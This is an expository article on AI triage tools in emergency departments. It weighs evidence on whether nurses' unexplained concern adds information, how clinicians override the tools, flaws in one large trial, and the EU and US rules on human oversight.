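For the bleeding patients, the researchers chose decision trees that check at most three conditions in a row, using the nine inputs and the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Their software combined these trees into one model until no single tree could improve it much. They then sorted patients into seven groups by the risk this model predicted. Within each group, the trees could do little more to predict outcomes, so any remaining link between physicians' decisions and outcomes probably reflected something the trees could not capture.

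The method also comes with a guarantee about how much a clinician's decision can help. If a group has a covariance of Cov(Y, Ŷ) between outcomes and decisions, then

error using the decision + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any model of that type + 2α

The error is again the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. On the left side, the prediction of each patient's risk uses only the physician's decision.

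Suppose that in a group of 100 patients, 40 have a bad outcome, and physicians admit 70, including 36 of those 40. The covariance is the share of patients with both a bad outcome and an admission, minus the share expected by chance: 0.36 − (0.40 × 0.70) = 0.08. By the formula, the improvement is at least 4 × 0.08² = 0.0256, apart from the tolerance. Predicting a 40% risk for everyone gives an error of 0.24. Predicting 51% for the admitted patients and 13% for the others lowers the error to about 0.21, a slightly larger improvement than the guaranteed minimum.

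The improvement was smaller in the real data. Among the 724 patients held back for testing, physicians' decisions still correlated with outcomes within some of the seven groups, most clearly in the fourth. But using those decisions in all seven groups reduced the error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily (0.128 to 0.161 and 0.121 to 0.154). The physicians apparently had extra information about some patients, but it was too little, or too crudely expressed in a yes-or-no decision, to make a clear difference overall.

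### Letting physicians decide only some cases

If physicians add information in only some groups, a hospital could ask for their judgment only in those groups. For each of the seven groups, it could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies.

One very cautious policy that Alur and colleagues highlight would automatically admit everyone in the group with a predicted risk of at least 90% and leave all other decisions to physicians. This would automate 7.6% of decisions but change none of the decisions in their data, because physicians had admitted all those patients anyway. The benefit would be to prevent a physician from mistakenly failing to admit such a patient.

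A more aggressive policy leaves only the fourth group to physicians and automates 86% of decisions. Among patients who could have gone home, it cuts the share admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%. But its sensitivity is 97.4%, compared with 99.7% for physicians, and guidelines recommend at least 99% for an algorithm used this way. Among 1,000 such patients, it would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but miss about ten more people who needed the hospital than physicians would. Alur and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for real use.

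The policy's true performance could be somewhat worse. The researchers compared more than 2,000 policies on the same 724 patients and reported the ones that did best, and a policy chosen this way usually owes some of its success to luck.

### Mount Sinai's nurses and a stronger model

A much larger study, *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), found no benefit from adding clinicians' predictions. Researchers asked triage nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. The nurses made their predictions at the end of triage. The analysis covered 46,912 visits in September and October 2024 and predictions from 574 nurses.

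The researchers had trained their model on earlier visits from a dataset of about 1.8 million. One part used decision trees to analyse data such as age, vital signs and medical history, while the other analysed the text of the triage notes. The model's AUC for predicting admission was 0.894. At a threshold of 30%, it identified 70.8% of the patients who were later admitted, compared with 64.8% for the nurses, and raised fewer false alarms.

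At a 50% threshold, the model alone was right in 86.7% of visits, compared with 86.2% when Nover and colleagues added the nurse's answer as a vote. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* called the lack of improvement surprising and took it as a sign that the model was strong enough alone.

People who favour following the score can fairly cite this result. It comes from ordinary triage nurses rather than physicians, and from a tool that uses much more of the record than nine inputs. But the study tested whether one way of combining the predictions improved accuracy, not whether the nurses had any information to add.

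Accuracy is a crude measure here because only 19% of these patients were admitted. Someone who answered "no" every time would have been right in 81% of visits, almost as often as the nurses (81.6%). The nurses' answers were still clearly informative, since more than half of the patients they expected to be admitted were admitted.

Adding information can also leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% chance of admission. Nurses predict admission for 400 of them, and 160 of those are admitted (40%). Of the other 600, 140 are admitted (23%). The nurses' predictions distinguish between patients the model rates the same. But both shares are below 50%, so the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is still "no" for every patient, and accuracy is 70% with or without the nurses. A department planning its beds would still want to know which patients had a 40% chance.

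The voting rule may have made the results worse. The combined system predicted admission only if more than half the votes supported it. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so a nurse could cancel an admission the model predicted but could never add one. People who want concern to prevail at triage propose that a nurse be able to add an admission but not cancel one.

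### How much of the nurse was already in the model

The model also had some of the nurses' judgment before they voted. Its inputs included the nurse's triage notes and the ESI level. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* points out that the ESI level depends partly on the nurse's clinical judgment. The ESI level, age and medical history were the model's three strongest single predictors.

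If a nurse at Mount Sinai is worried by how the man with the stomach ache looks and moves him to level 2, the model therefore receives level 2 as an input. Over the full period of the data, hospitals admitted 38.6% of level 2 patients and 16.0% of level 3 patients, so the change is likely to raise his predicted chance of admission considerably. When she then answers "yes" to the extra question, she mostly repeats information the model already has, so the combined prediction will hardly improve even if her concern was well founded.

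This would support the view that departments should record concern, since it suggests that a tool can pick up some of it through the acuity level. It also means the study can't justify removing the nurse. To find out how much the model relies on her, researchers would need to retrain it without the ESI level and her notes and see how much worse it did.

Admission is also a poor test of unexplained concern because it is a doctor's decision and partly reflects hospital practice, which a model trained on more than a million visits can learn better than one nurse can. A nurse worried about a man's grey face is trying to predict whether he is dangerously ill, and she could be right about that but still be poor at predicting admissions.

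Mount Sinai's nurses could answer only yes or no, so the study couldn't separate their confident predictions from guesses. Nover and colleagues report that a 2017 study by Cameron and colleagues found that a simple score predicted admission better than nurses did overall, but that nurses did better when they were more confident. Cameron and colleagues suggested using the score unless the nurse felt certain. That rule is less useful for a nurse who has only a vague sense that something is wrong.

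Neither study settles whether triage nurses have private information about dangerous illness. The bleeding study found that physicians had private information, but only relative to a short list of inputs. The Mount Sinai study looked at triage nurses and used a fuller record, but part of that record came from the nurses' judgment, and the outcome was another clinician's decision. Running ExpertTest on a triage tool's full record, with confirmed critical illness as the outcome, would come closer to an answer. If that record included the ESI level, the test would detect only knowledge that nurses had not already expressed through the level, so researchers would have to leave it out to test whether nurses know anything beyond the other data.

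### Why the tool can't choose which patients need a second look

Under deferral, the system decides which cases go to a human. The policy that left only one group of bleeding patients to physicians is an example. Deferral saves clinicians' time and seems a sensible compromise for triage, with the tool handling routine patients and passing difficult ones to an experienced nurse.

But a system that has only the record can't pick out the grey-faced patients. If 1,000 patients have the same record as the man with the stomach ache, and 10 of them are critically ill, the system can send either all 1,000 to the nurse or none.

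Many deferral systems send clinicians the cases in which the tool is least certain, such as a patient with a 50% risk. They would be unlikely to send this man, because at a 1% risk, a prediction that he isn't critically ill should be right 99 times out of 100. That confidence is justified for the 1,000 patients as a group, but it means that the ten who are critically ill would probably not be sent to a clinician.

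A hospital could train its triage system on past visits to defer to nurses on the types of patient for whom their judgment helps most, perhaps older patients with vague complaints. This would make better use of nurses' time, but the system still couldn't identify an individual whose danger is missing from the record. To catch that patient, either someone who has seen them must be able to raise the alarm without a prompt from the system, or the hospital must add what that person sees to the record, through a rating of concern, a tick box or a camera.

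Deferral also saves less work at triage than it did with the bleeding patients, because somebody usually has to greet patients, ask about their symptoms and take their blood pressure before the tool can score them. A department that assigns its least experienced staff to this because the tool will make the decision could lose the unrecorded information it hoped to keep.

### Counting the same evidence twice

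If nurses do have private information, a department can multiply the tool's odds by the likelihood ratio for a nurse's concern only if that ratio doesn't count the patient's record again:

new odds = odds from the record × (chance she worries if he is ill ÷ chance she worries if he is not)

Both chances in the brackets must refer to patients with the same record as his, so it would be a mistake to use a ratio from a study of patients with differing records.

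An extreme, invented case shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a nurse knows only what is in the record. She worries about 60% of patients with a risky record and 10% of those with a safe one, whether or not they are ill.

| | Critically ill | Worried about | Not critically ill | Worried about | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky record | 100 | 60 | 900 | 540 | 1.0 |
| Safe record | 100 | 10 | 9,900 | 990 | 1.0 |
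| Everyone | 200 | 70 | 10,800 | 1,530 | 2.5 |

Overall, she worries about 35% of the critically ill patients and 14% of the others, a ratio of about 2.5. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that her concern was useful. But a patient with a risky record has a 10% risk whether she worries about him or not. Multiplying his odds by 2.5 would raise the estimate to about 22%, more than double his actual risk, because the calculation would count his record twice.

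ExpertTest's null hypothesis is in effect that the ratio is 1.0 within every group of patients with identical records, as it is here. Rejecting it shows that the ratio differs from 1.0 for at least some records, but a low p-value doesn't show by how much.

The ratio for all patients can also be too low for the patients in dispute. On a busy shift, nurses might worry about nearly everyone with a high score, so their concern wouldn't help tell those patients apart. But they might worry about someone with a low score only when something is badly wrong.

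Comparing patients with similar scores, as with the ratings of concern, avoids both mistakes. With enough data, a hospital can do this by fitting an equation such as

log odds of illness = a + b × (log odds from the tool) + c × (1 if the nurse is worried, 0 if not)

Her concern then multiplies the odds by a factor of e^c, after allowing for the score. For the nurse in the table, c would be 0 and the factor 1. If the factor seems to differ between low and high scores, the hospital should estimate it separately for each.

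The invented ratio of 4.4 would move the man with the stomach ache to level 2 only if it came from patients with scores like his. If 4.4 were the ratio for all arrivals and the ratio for low-scoring patients were 2, his risk would rise from 1% to about 2%, and he would stay at level 3.

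## Whether clinicians overrule the tool in the right cases

Suppose the nurse knows something about the man with the stomach ache that isn't in his record. Her knowledge helps him only if she overrides the tool, and it helps the department only if she also accepts the tool's triage level for the many patients about whom she knows nothing extra. Even a nurse with plenty of private information could waste it by deferring to the tool when she has noticed something, or by overruling it when she is just tired.

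### Three departments before and after TriageGO

The main study of an AI triage tool in live use is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). Taylor and colleagues compared more than 170,000 visits to three emergency departments in the northeastern United States before and after the departments introduced TriageGO. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press article that quotes the paper at length, reports that the tool showed the nurse a recommended ESI level and a short written justification on screen. The nurse recorded whether she agreed and assigned her own level.

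With the tool, nurses gave a high-acuity level (1 or 2) to 83.1% of the patients who went on to die in hospital or enter intensive care, up from 78.8%. They became no better at identifying patients who needed emergency surgery.

Extra caution, which catches more critical cases by moving more patients up, doesn't explain the improvement. These nurses made almost 9% fewer high-acuity assignments than before, and low-acuity assignments (level 4 or 5) rose by 48.2%. Either the nurses were sorting patients better or the patients had changed. The average time to discharge also fell by as much as 82 minutes, and high-acuity patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

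The study compared six months before the tool with six months after, so its results could reflect a change in the patients or other conditions. For example, a bad flu season or a group of new nurses could have affected only one period. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the seasonal problem. They did not establish whether patients ended up healthier, which matters most for the extra people at levels 4 and 5. Shorter average stays would not show whether a few of them deteriorated at home or in the waiting room.

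The evaluators were also not independent of the tool. Levin, one of the paper's authors, had led the work on the 2018 model behind TriageGO. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the tool's finances, lists three of the 2025 paper's authors as affiliated with Danaher Diagnostics, a commercial company. Such ties are common in this field and don't make the results wrong, but an outside team should repeat the evaluation.

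### Why the nurses who agreed did better

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Those who often agreed usually did better than the tool alone would have, while those who seldom agreed always did worse. A hospital manager might conclude that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

Good nurses will agree with a good tool even if they never look at it, so agreement alone doesn't show that a nurse relied on the tool. Suppose a tool makes the right yes-or-no decision for 80 of every 100 patients. One nurse is right 90% of the time on her own and another 60% of the time. Both ignore the tool, and their mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes. The first nurse would still agree with it for about 74 of every 100 patients, and the second for about 56.

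| Per 100 patients | Better nurse | Weaker nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the tool | 74 | 56 |
| Disagrees and is right | 18 | 12 |
| Disagrees and is wrong | 8 | 32 |
| Right overall | 90 | 60 |

The better nurse agrees with the tool more often than the weaker nurse does and outperforms it, while the weaker nurse does worse than the tool. The study found the same pattern, but in this example the tool influenced neither nurse. If the manager ordered both nurses to follow the tool every time, the weaker one would improve from 60 to 80 and the better one would fall from 90 to 80.

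Taylor and colleagues likewise point out that the nurses who agreed more with the tool may have been better at triage to begin with, and so better at judging when it was right. They may also have worked different shifts or seen different patients from the nurses who agreed less. To learn whether agreeing helps, researchers would have to randomly show or hide the recommendation for each patient, then compare each nurse's decisions with and without it.

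In the example, the better nurse makes ten more correct decisions than the tool because she makes 18 good overrides and 8 bad ones. Whether a nurse does better or worse than the tool depends on whether her good overrides outnumber her bad ones. Real triage has five levels and several outcomes, so the calculation is more complicated, but the study's grouping suggests that some nurses overrule the tool in mostly the right cases and others in mostly the wrong ones. A department that treats all overrides alike would be too hard on the first group and too easy on the second. It would also have trouble telling them apart early on, since a new nurse has made few overrides and hardly any of her patients are critically ill.

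### A trial of 18,000 patients with implausible results

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a far larger benefit from AI triage. The study compared the ESI, the Manchester Triage System and Infermedica, a commercial tool, at a public hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in late 2024. Nurses triaged 6,000 adults with each system. With Infermedica, the nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms. The tool displays further questions, then produces a risk score and a recommended category.

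| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor (minutes) | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients classed as "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Average satisfaction out of 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Lowest and highest satisfaction scores | 8 and 10 | 7 and 9 | 6 and 8 |

In the headline result, the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

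An interval that narrow requires a great many deaths. Its width depends mostly on the number of deaths in each group, through the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio:

(ln 0.47 − ln 0.32) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.098 ≈ √(1/deaths with Infermedica + 1/deaths with Manchester)

About 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 370 in the Manchester group fit both the interval and the ratio of 0.39. Boğa also reports an odds ratio of 0.61 against the ESI, which implies about 240 deaths in the ESI group. Deaths across the three groups would total about 760, or 33 a day in one emergency department, even though the study excluded patients who arrived with unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment.

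The Manchester group's implied death rate is about 6%, counting only deaths before patients left the department. By comparison, 1.2% of adults in Rome died or went to intensive care within 24 hours, a figure that included the most urgent cases. In the Copenhagen trial, 3.4% died within a month.

The effect is also much larger than in more convincing research. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which software read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 patients and warned the responsible doctors about those at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died with the warnings and 4.3% without them, an odds ratio of about 0.83. A triage tool that saves 20 minutes of waiting seems unlikely to have a much larger effect than these direct warnings.

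The groups may have differed from the start. Boğa classed patients as poor risk if they had severely abnormal vital signs, life-threatening symptoms or a need for immediate treatment, and reports using the same definition for all three systems. A triage system can't change a patient's blood pressure on arrival, so random allocation should have put about the same share of these patients in each group. The Manchester group had twice as many. Either its patients were sicker from the start, or the classification depended on which system the nurse used. Boğa treats the difference as a sign that Infermedica assesses severity better. An imbalance can't explain the result against the ESI, since the Infermedica and ESI groups had nearly equal shares. But the definition of poor risk closely matches the study's own exclusion criteria, yet the study included 2,404 such patients.

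Other figures are just as odd. No patient in the Infermedica group rated the visit below 8 out of 10, and none in the Manchester group rated it above 8. In each group, the scores are spread almost exactly as they would be if equal numbers of patients had given each of three neighbouring scores. The table of scores covers 6,000 patients per group, or 18,000 in total, but only 12,800 answered the survey. Two physicians checked 300 cases per group for triage errors, and the reported error rate for Infermedica is 0.93%. That rate is impossible with 300 cases, because two errors would be 0.67% and three would be 1%.

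Boğa describes the study as randomised in some places and observational in others. The ethics committee approved it in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended, and waived consent on the grounds that patients had received only standard care. The hospital's standard care was a three-colour system, which was not among the three systems compared.

These inconsistencies are serious enough that nobody should cite the odds ratio of 0.39 as evidence that AI triage saves lives until someone independent has checked the patient data, though they don't show what went wrong. Even if the figure were right, it would not help with the case of the man with the stomach ache, because Boğa does not report how often nurses overruled Infermedica or what happened when they did.

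### Doctors who saw a score and kept their plans

A Dutch trial, by contrast, found that an accurate tool changed almost nothing. The trial, MARS-ED, tested RISKINDEX, a score that uses routine blood results, age and sex to predict death within 31 days. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports the results for 1,303 adults whom internal medicine specialists saw in the emergency department at Maastricht. Their median age was 69. The researchers randomly assigned 644 patients to doctors who saw the score and 659 to ordinary care.

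The doctors also answered three questions about each patient. The *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* lists these as whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days, how concerned they were about the patient's health, and how severely ill they found the patient. RISKINDEX predicted death better than any of the answers, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.74 for concern, 0.76 for severity and 0.73 for surprise. Zelis and colleagues had found an AUC of 0.75 for doctors' concern about older patients, so the Dutch figures for concern are at least consistent.

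Seeing the score changed the treatment plan for one patient out of 644. Forty-five patients died in each group, and admissions and lengths of stay were similar. Yet the score was higher than the doctors expected in 26.6% of cases (roughly 170 patients) and lower in 24.6% (roughly 160).

These 300-plus cases were not overrides, because RISKINDEX doesn't give doctors a recommendation to accept or reject, as a triage tool does when it recommends a level to a nurse. A doctor who learns that an elderly man with advanced cancer is likely to die within the month may already have the right plan for him. The doctors also saw the score only after they had finished their assessment and made a preliminary plan, when it was less likely to change their minds.

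Whether the recommendation comes before or after the assessment matters in triage too. A nurse who sees it first may cut the assessment short, while one who sees it last may ignore it. The researchers could learn more from the trial about which is worse by comparing death rates between patients whose scores were higher than expected and the rest. If patients with surprisingly high scores died of something treatable, the doctors were wrong not to change their plans.

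*Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* reports a similar result from another emergency department, where a tool's predictions of hospital admission stayed accurate in live use but staff seldom used them. A hospital has to check that clinicians look at a tool's predictions before asking whether they overrule it wisely.

### Two decades of overrides in Canada

Canadian hospitals have much longer experience with software that recommends a triage level. The software applies the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS), which runs from 1 to 5 like the ESI. It follows written rules and doesn't learn from past visits, but nurses can change its recommendation, so the same question applies of whether they overrule it in the right cases.

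Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 229,744 adult patients at one large hospital. Nurses changed the triage level the computer had assigned to 19,566 of them (8.5%), usually to a more urgent one. The researchers grouped these patients by the computer's level and again by the nurse's. The patients nurses put at level 4 or 5 were less likely to die, be admitted or need an intensive care consultation than those the computer put there. At levels 1 and 2, the patients nurses put there had these outcomes at least as often as those the computer did.

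The patients nurses moved from level 3 to level 4 were healthier as a group than those they moved from level 4 to level 3. Random overrides would have produced the opposite result, because the computer's rules have some value and the patients it puts at level 3 should be sicker on average than those it puts at level 4. The nurses must have been responding to something about the patients that the computer's level did not reflect.

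This is the best evidence so far that nurses tend to override in the right direction. Some of it could be circular, because an urgent label itself makes a patient more likely to get a consultation or a bed, though this is less likely to explain the deaths. The comparison also leaves out the 91.5% of patients whose level nobody changed, some of whom probably needed an override. A nurse who overrides only in the most obvious cases will look excellent in a study that leaves out the patients she didn't override.

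The overrides may have had ordinary reasons. Southern Health, a Canadian health authority, told nurses in its staff guidance to override the software and write down why if they wanted to apply new triage criteria, because the software had not yet been updated. A nurse who does this disagrees with the software because she is using newer criteria, not because she has private information about the patient.

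An older experiment shows how much nurses' circumstances affect their decisions to override the tool. In *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* (Dong, Bullard and colleagues, 2007), a duty nurse and a study nurse separately assessed each of 1,068 patients at a busy Canadian hospital. Both used a CTAS program called eTRIAGE, and the study nurse didn't know the duty nurse's decision.

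| | Duty nurses | Study nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 24 (2.2%) | 97 (9.1%) |
| To a more urgent level | 14 | 27 |
| To a less urgent level | 10 | 70 |
| Overrides among 114 patients with abdominal complaints | 4 | 15 |

The study nurses overrode the program four times as often as the duty nurses did for the same patients, mostly to lower the level. Afterward, the study nurses suggested that duty nurses in a crowded department were less willing to spend time on an override. There were also only two study nurses, who may have come to feel like experts on the program. Neither explanation concerns how ill the patients were. Dong and colleagues did not follow the patients to find out which nurses were right, so the duty nurses may have missed patients who needed a different level, or the study nurses may have overridden the program too often.

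eTRIAGE asked nurses to explain each override, and one explanation it accepted was "impression of higher acuity". That is close to an unexplained concern with an official name. A hospital that kept such entries could pick out these patients and look up what happened to them.

If nurses override the software because of something visible about the patient, other people who saw the patient might agree with the overrides. *Prehospital Application of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale* (Leeies, ffrench and colleagues, 2016) provides a rough test. Paramedics in Winnipeg assigned a CTAS level to 14,378 adults they brought to hospital, without the triage nurses knowing the level. The weighted kappa for agreement between the paramedics and the nurses' software was 0.437. After the nurses' overrides it was 0.452, an increase small enough to be due to chance. But the paramedics worked from a paper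 booklet and weren't allowed to override it, so a paramedic who thought a patient looked dreadful couldn't change the level to reflect that.

Ontario's newer program, eCTAS, calculates a recommended level from the complaint, the vital signs and details the nurse selects. McLeod, Grewal and colleagues (2021) found that it moved patients from more urgent to less urgent levels, much as TriageGO did. Admission rates then rose among patients at levels 3 and 4, and the researchers could not tell whether the new levels were appropriate. When software assigns patients less urgent levels, the sicker ones among them depend more on a nurse who is willing to overrule it.

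### Why people misjudge when to override

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It might explain why the duty nurses in Dong's study rarely overrode the tool, although lack of time would explain it equally well. Experimenters separate these explanations by giving some clinicians deliberately wrong advice and comparing them with clinicians who get no advice.

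A rise in overall accuracy can hide worse performance on the cases the tool gets wrong, which are the cases for which the department kept a human. Suppose a nurse working alone would be right about 70 of 100 patients, and a tool is right about 85. With the tool's advice, she gets 80 of those 85 right, but only 4 of the 15 that the tool gets wrong. Her total rises from 70 to 84, but on her own she would probably have got about 10 of those 15 right.

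Experiments of this kind usually rely on written cases, which limits what we can learn from them about unexplained concern. The clinician and the machine read the same text, so the clinician can resist bad advice only by reasoning better from the same facts. A triage nurse can also see the patient, which could make her harder to mislead. But she could also start to doubt what she saw because the tool lists three good reasons for assigning level 3.

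In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The history improved their assessments on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. The same double counting can give too much weight to a nurse's concern.

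Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that when people combine their own estimate with an algorithm's, they tend to give the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. They should rely on it almost completely when they have no extra information, and much less when they do.

In an invented triage example, the tool puts two patients at a 1% risk of critical illness, below the 4% at which level 2 begins. The nurse correctly estimates the risk of the first, the man with the grey face, at 6%. She puts the second at 8% only because he reminds her of a patient who died last week, but his actual risk is 1%.

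| | Tool | Nurse | Real risk | Average of tool and nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with the grey face | 1% | 6% | 6% | 3.5% |
| Man who reminds her of someone | 1% | 8% | 1% | 4.5% |

If she averages her estimate with the tool's each time, the man in danger stays at level 3 and the other man moves up to level 2. No other fixed weight works for both men, because she would have to give her own estimate a weight of at least 60% to move the man in danger up, and less than about 43% to leave the other man where he is.

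Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people forecasting product demand made better adjustments to the algorithm's forecasts when they were told which facts it had used. The same information would help a nurse who has noticed the man's colour, but much less if she couldn't say what worried her.

### A study of overrides without a reason

None of these studies isolates overrides made without a stated reason. The Canadian data come closest, but they group overrides based on vague unease with those made because the nurse had just heard about a drug or knew a rule the software lacks. They also omit cases in which a nurse was worried but saw that the software had assigned level 3 and did not override it. To judge whether clinicians override in the right cases, researchers need data on the concerns clinicians dropped as well as the ones they acted on.

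The study proposed earlier for measuring how well concern predicts illness would need only two additions to test whether nurses overrule the tool in the right cases. When the nurse records whether she is worried and whether she can say why, she would also record her own triage level, before seeing the tool's. After seeing it, she would choose the final level and, if she overruled the tool, select a reason from a short list that includes "I can't say".

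The researchers would then take every patient for whom the nurse at first wanted a more urgent level than the tool but couldn't say why, and compare the cases where she kept her level with those where she accepted the tool's. If nurses override wisely, a larger share of the first group should turn out to be ill. If the true shares were 4% and 1%, the study would need about 420 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If nurses have such a concern about 6% of the patients the tool rates low priority, and accept the tool's level half the time, the study would need about 14,000 low-priority patients, which a few large departments could provide within months. Equal shares would mean that nurses were no better than chance at deciding which of their hunches to act on, even if the hunches were informative.

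Committing to a triage level first could make nurses less willing to change their minds, as it may have done with the doctors in Maastricht. Researchers could check by leaving out that step on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the number of overrides with the number on other shifts.

The researchers would also need to find out whether acting on these overrides helps anyone. They could randomly assign each patient with an unexplained override either to go straight to level 2 or to be seen within ten minutes by a second experienced nurse, who would move the patient up if she was worried too. Both groups would get prompt attention because it would be wrong to leave a worrying patient unattended for the sake of comparison. The researchers would measure how soon the seriously ill patients in each group got treatment and how much longer everyone else in the waiting room had to wait.

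## Who has the last word, and what an override rule should contain

A hospital can tell its nurses that they have the last word and still make it hard for them to override the tool. A nurse who expects a reprimand, or who would have to leave a queue of patients to argue her case, may accept the tool's triage level even when she has good grounds to reject it.

### Two hospitals

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman who arrived at an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told another nurse, Adam Hart, to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear extra fluid, and he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The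 charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart could state his reason. He named the catheter, which anyone could look at, and explained the harm he feared. The catheter was missing from the alert, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Everyone agreed that the woman's case was urgent and disagreed only about how to treat her. The account is Hart's own, the hospital would not discuss the case, and nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed her.

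The case is better evidence of how an alert can become an order. The software only raised a flag, but a protocol required treatment for flagged patients and a senior colleague enforced it. Hart had an excellent reason to object, and it prevailed because a doctor happened to be within earshot. A nurse who could say only that she didn't like the look of the woman would probably have lost the argument. An override rule therefore has to cover disagreements with colleagues acting on the tool's output and should name someone who can settle them within minutes.

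UMass Memorial Medical Center tried to address nurses' fear of punishment in advance. The nurses worried about KATE's mistakes and their own liability, and Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program* reports that they also feared the hospital would use the tool to penalise errors. Ken Shanahan told TechTarget that managers worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local bargaining committee to make clear that nurses would keep the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE. Both articles rely on the hospital's account, and neither quotes a written agreement. A contract clause would protect nurses better than a promise made in talks because they could enforce it.

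Shanahan also says that one nurse was won over after she disagreed with KATE and the patient then had a seizure. This is a single anecdote from the manager who chose the tool. It doesn't establish that KATE had detected anything related to the seizure, and it doesn't include a count of the disagreements in which the nurse was right. A story like this can weaken the right to override, because a nurse who has heard it may hesitate to use that right, whatever the hospital has promised. UMass Memorial Health has since extended KATE to seven emergency departments.

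Elsewhere, nurses have negotiated rules about AI in their contracts. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* cites a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, in which 29% said they could not override AI with their own judgment. The union campaigns against automated care and the survey was not specific to triage, so the figure is only a rough sign of how common the problem is. At Mission Hospital in North Carolina, the union says its 2024 contract prevents the hospital from using AI without union approval. Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026) reports that AI was also discussed in negotiations between nurses and a Michigan hospital.

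Approval clauses give nurses influence over which tools a hospital adopts, but they don't help a nurse who disagrees with an approved tool during a shift. A contract would need separate wording to protect individual overrides.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the suppliers and users of high-risk systems, which include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (Annex III, point 5(d)).

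Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A supplier would therefore have to make overriding possible, and a hospital would have to give someone the authority to do it. Neither article prohibits a hospital from disciplining a nurse for an override, settles whether she must give a reason, or sets a time limit. If a nurse had to type a paragraph and wait for a supervisor's approval, a regulator would have to decide whether she could really override the tool.

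None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices.

It is unclear which date a triage tool has to meet. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, puts tools that prioritise emergency patients under Annex III if they perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reads the Commission's draft as covering such tools "even without" a formal clinical assessment, which suggests that it might also cover tools that do make one. A tool that estimates a patient's chance of needing intensive care arguably does make a clinical assessment,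 which could make it a medical device and bring in the later date.

The Act will apply to a system that entered service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that installs a triage tool in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to meet Article 14.

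A weaker duty already requires suppliers and users of AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account the staff's training and the setting in which they work. The amended Act doesn't oblige them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A hospital could use this training to teach nurses about automation bias and the information the tool lacks.

### American law

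In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains when software for clinicians falls outside the definition of a device. It must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
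3. It supports a clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Urgency matters most for the fourth criterion. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet it, because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. It lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. None of its examples is an emergency department acuity score, but a triage nurse has about two minutes, so a tool that recommends an acuity level would have difficulty meeting the criterion.

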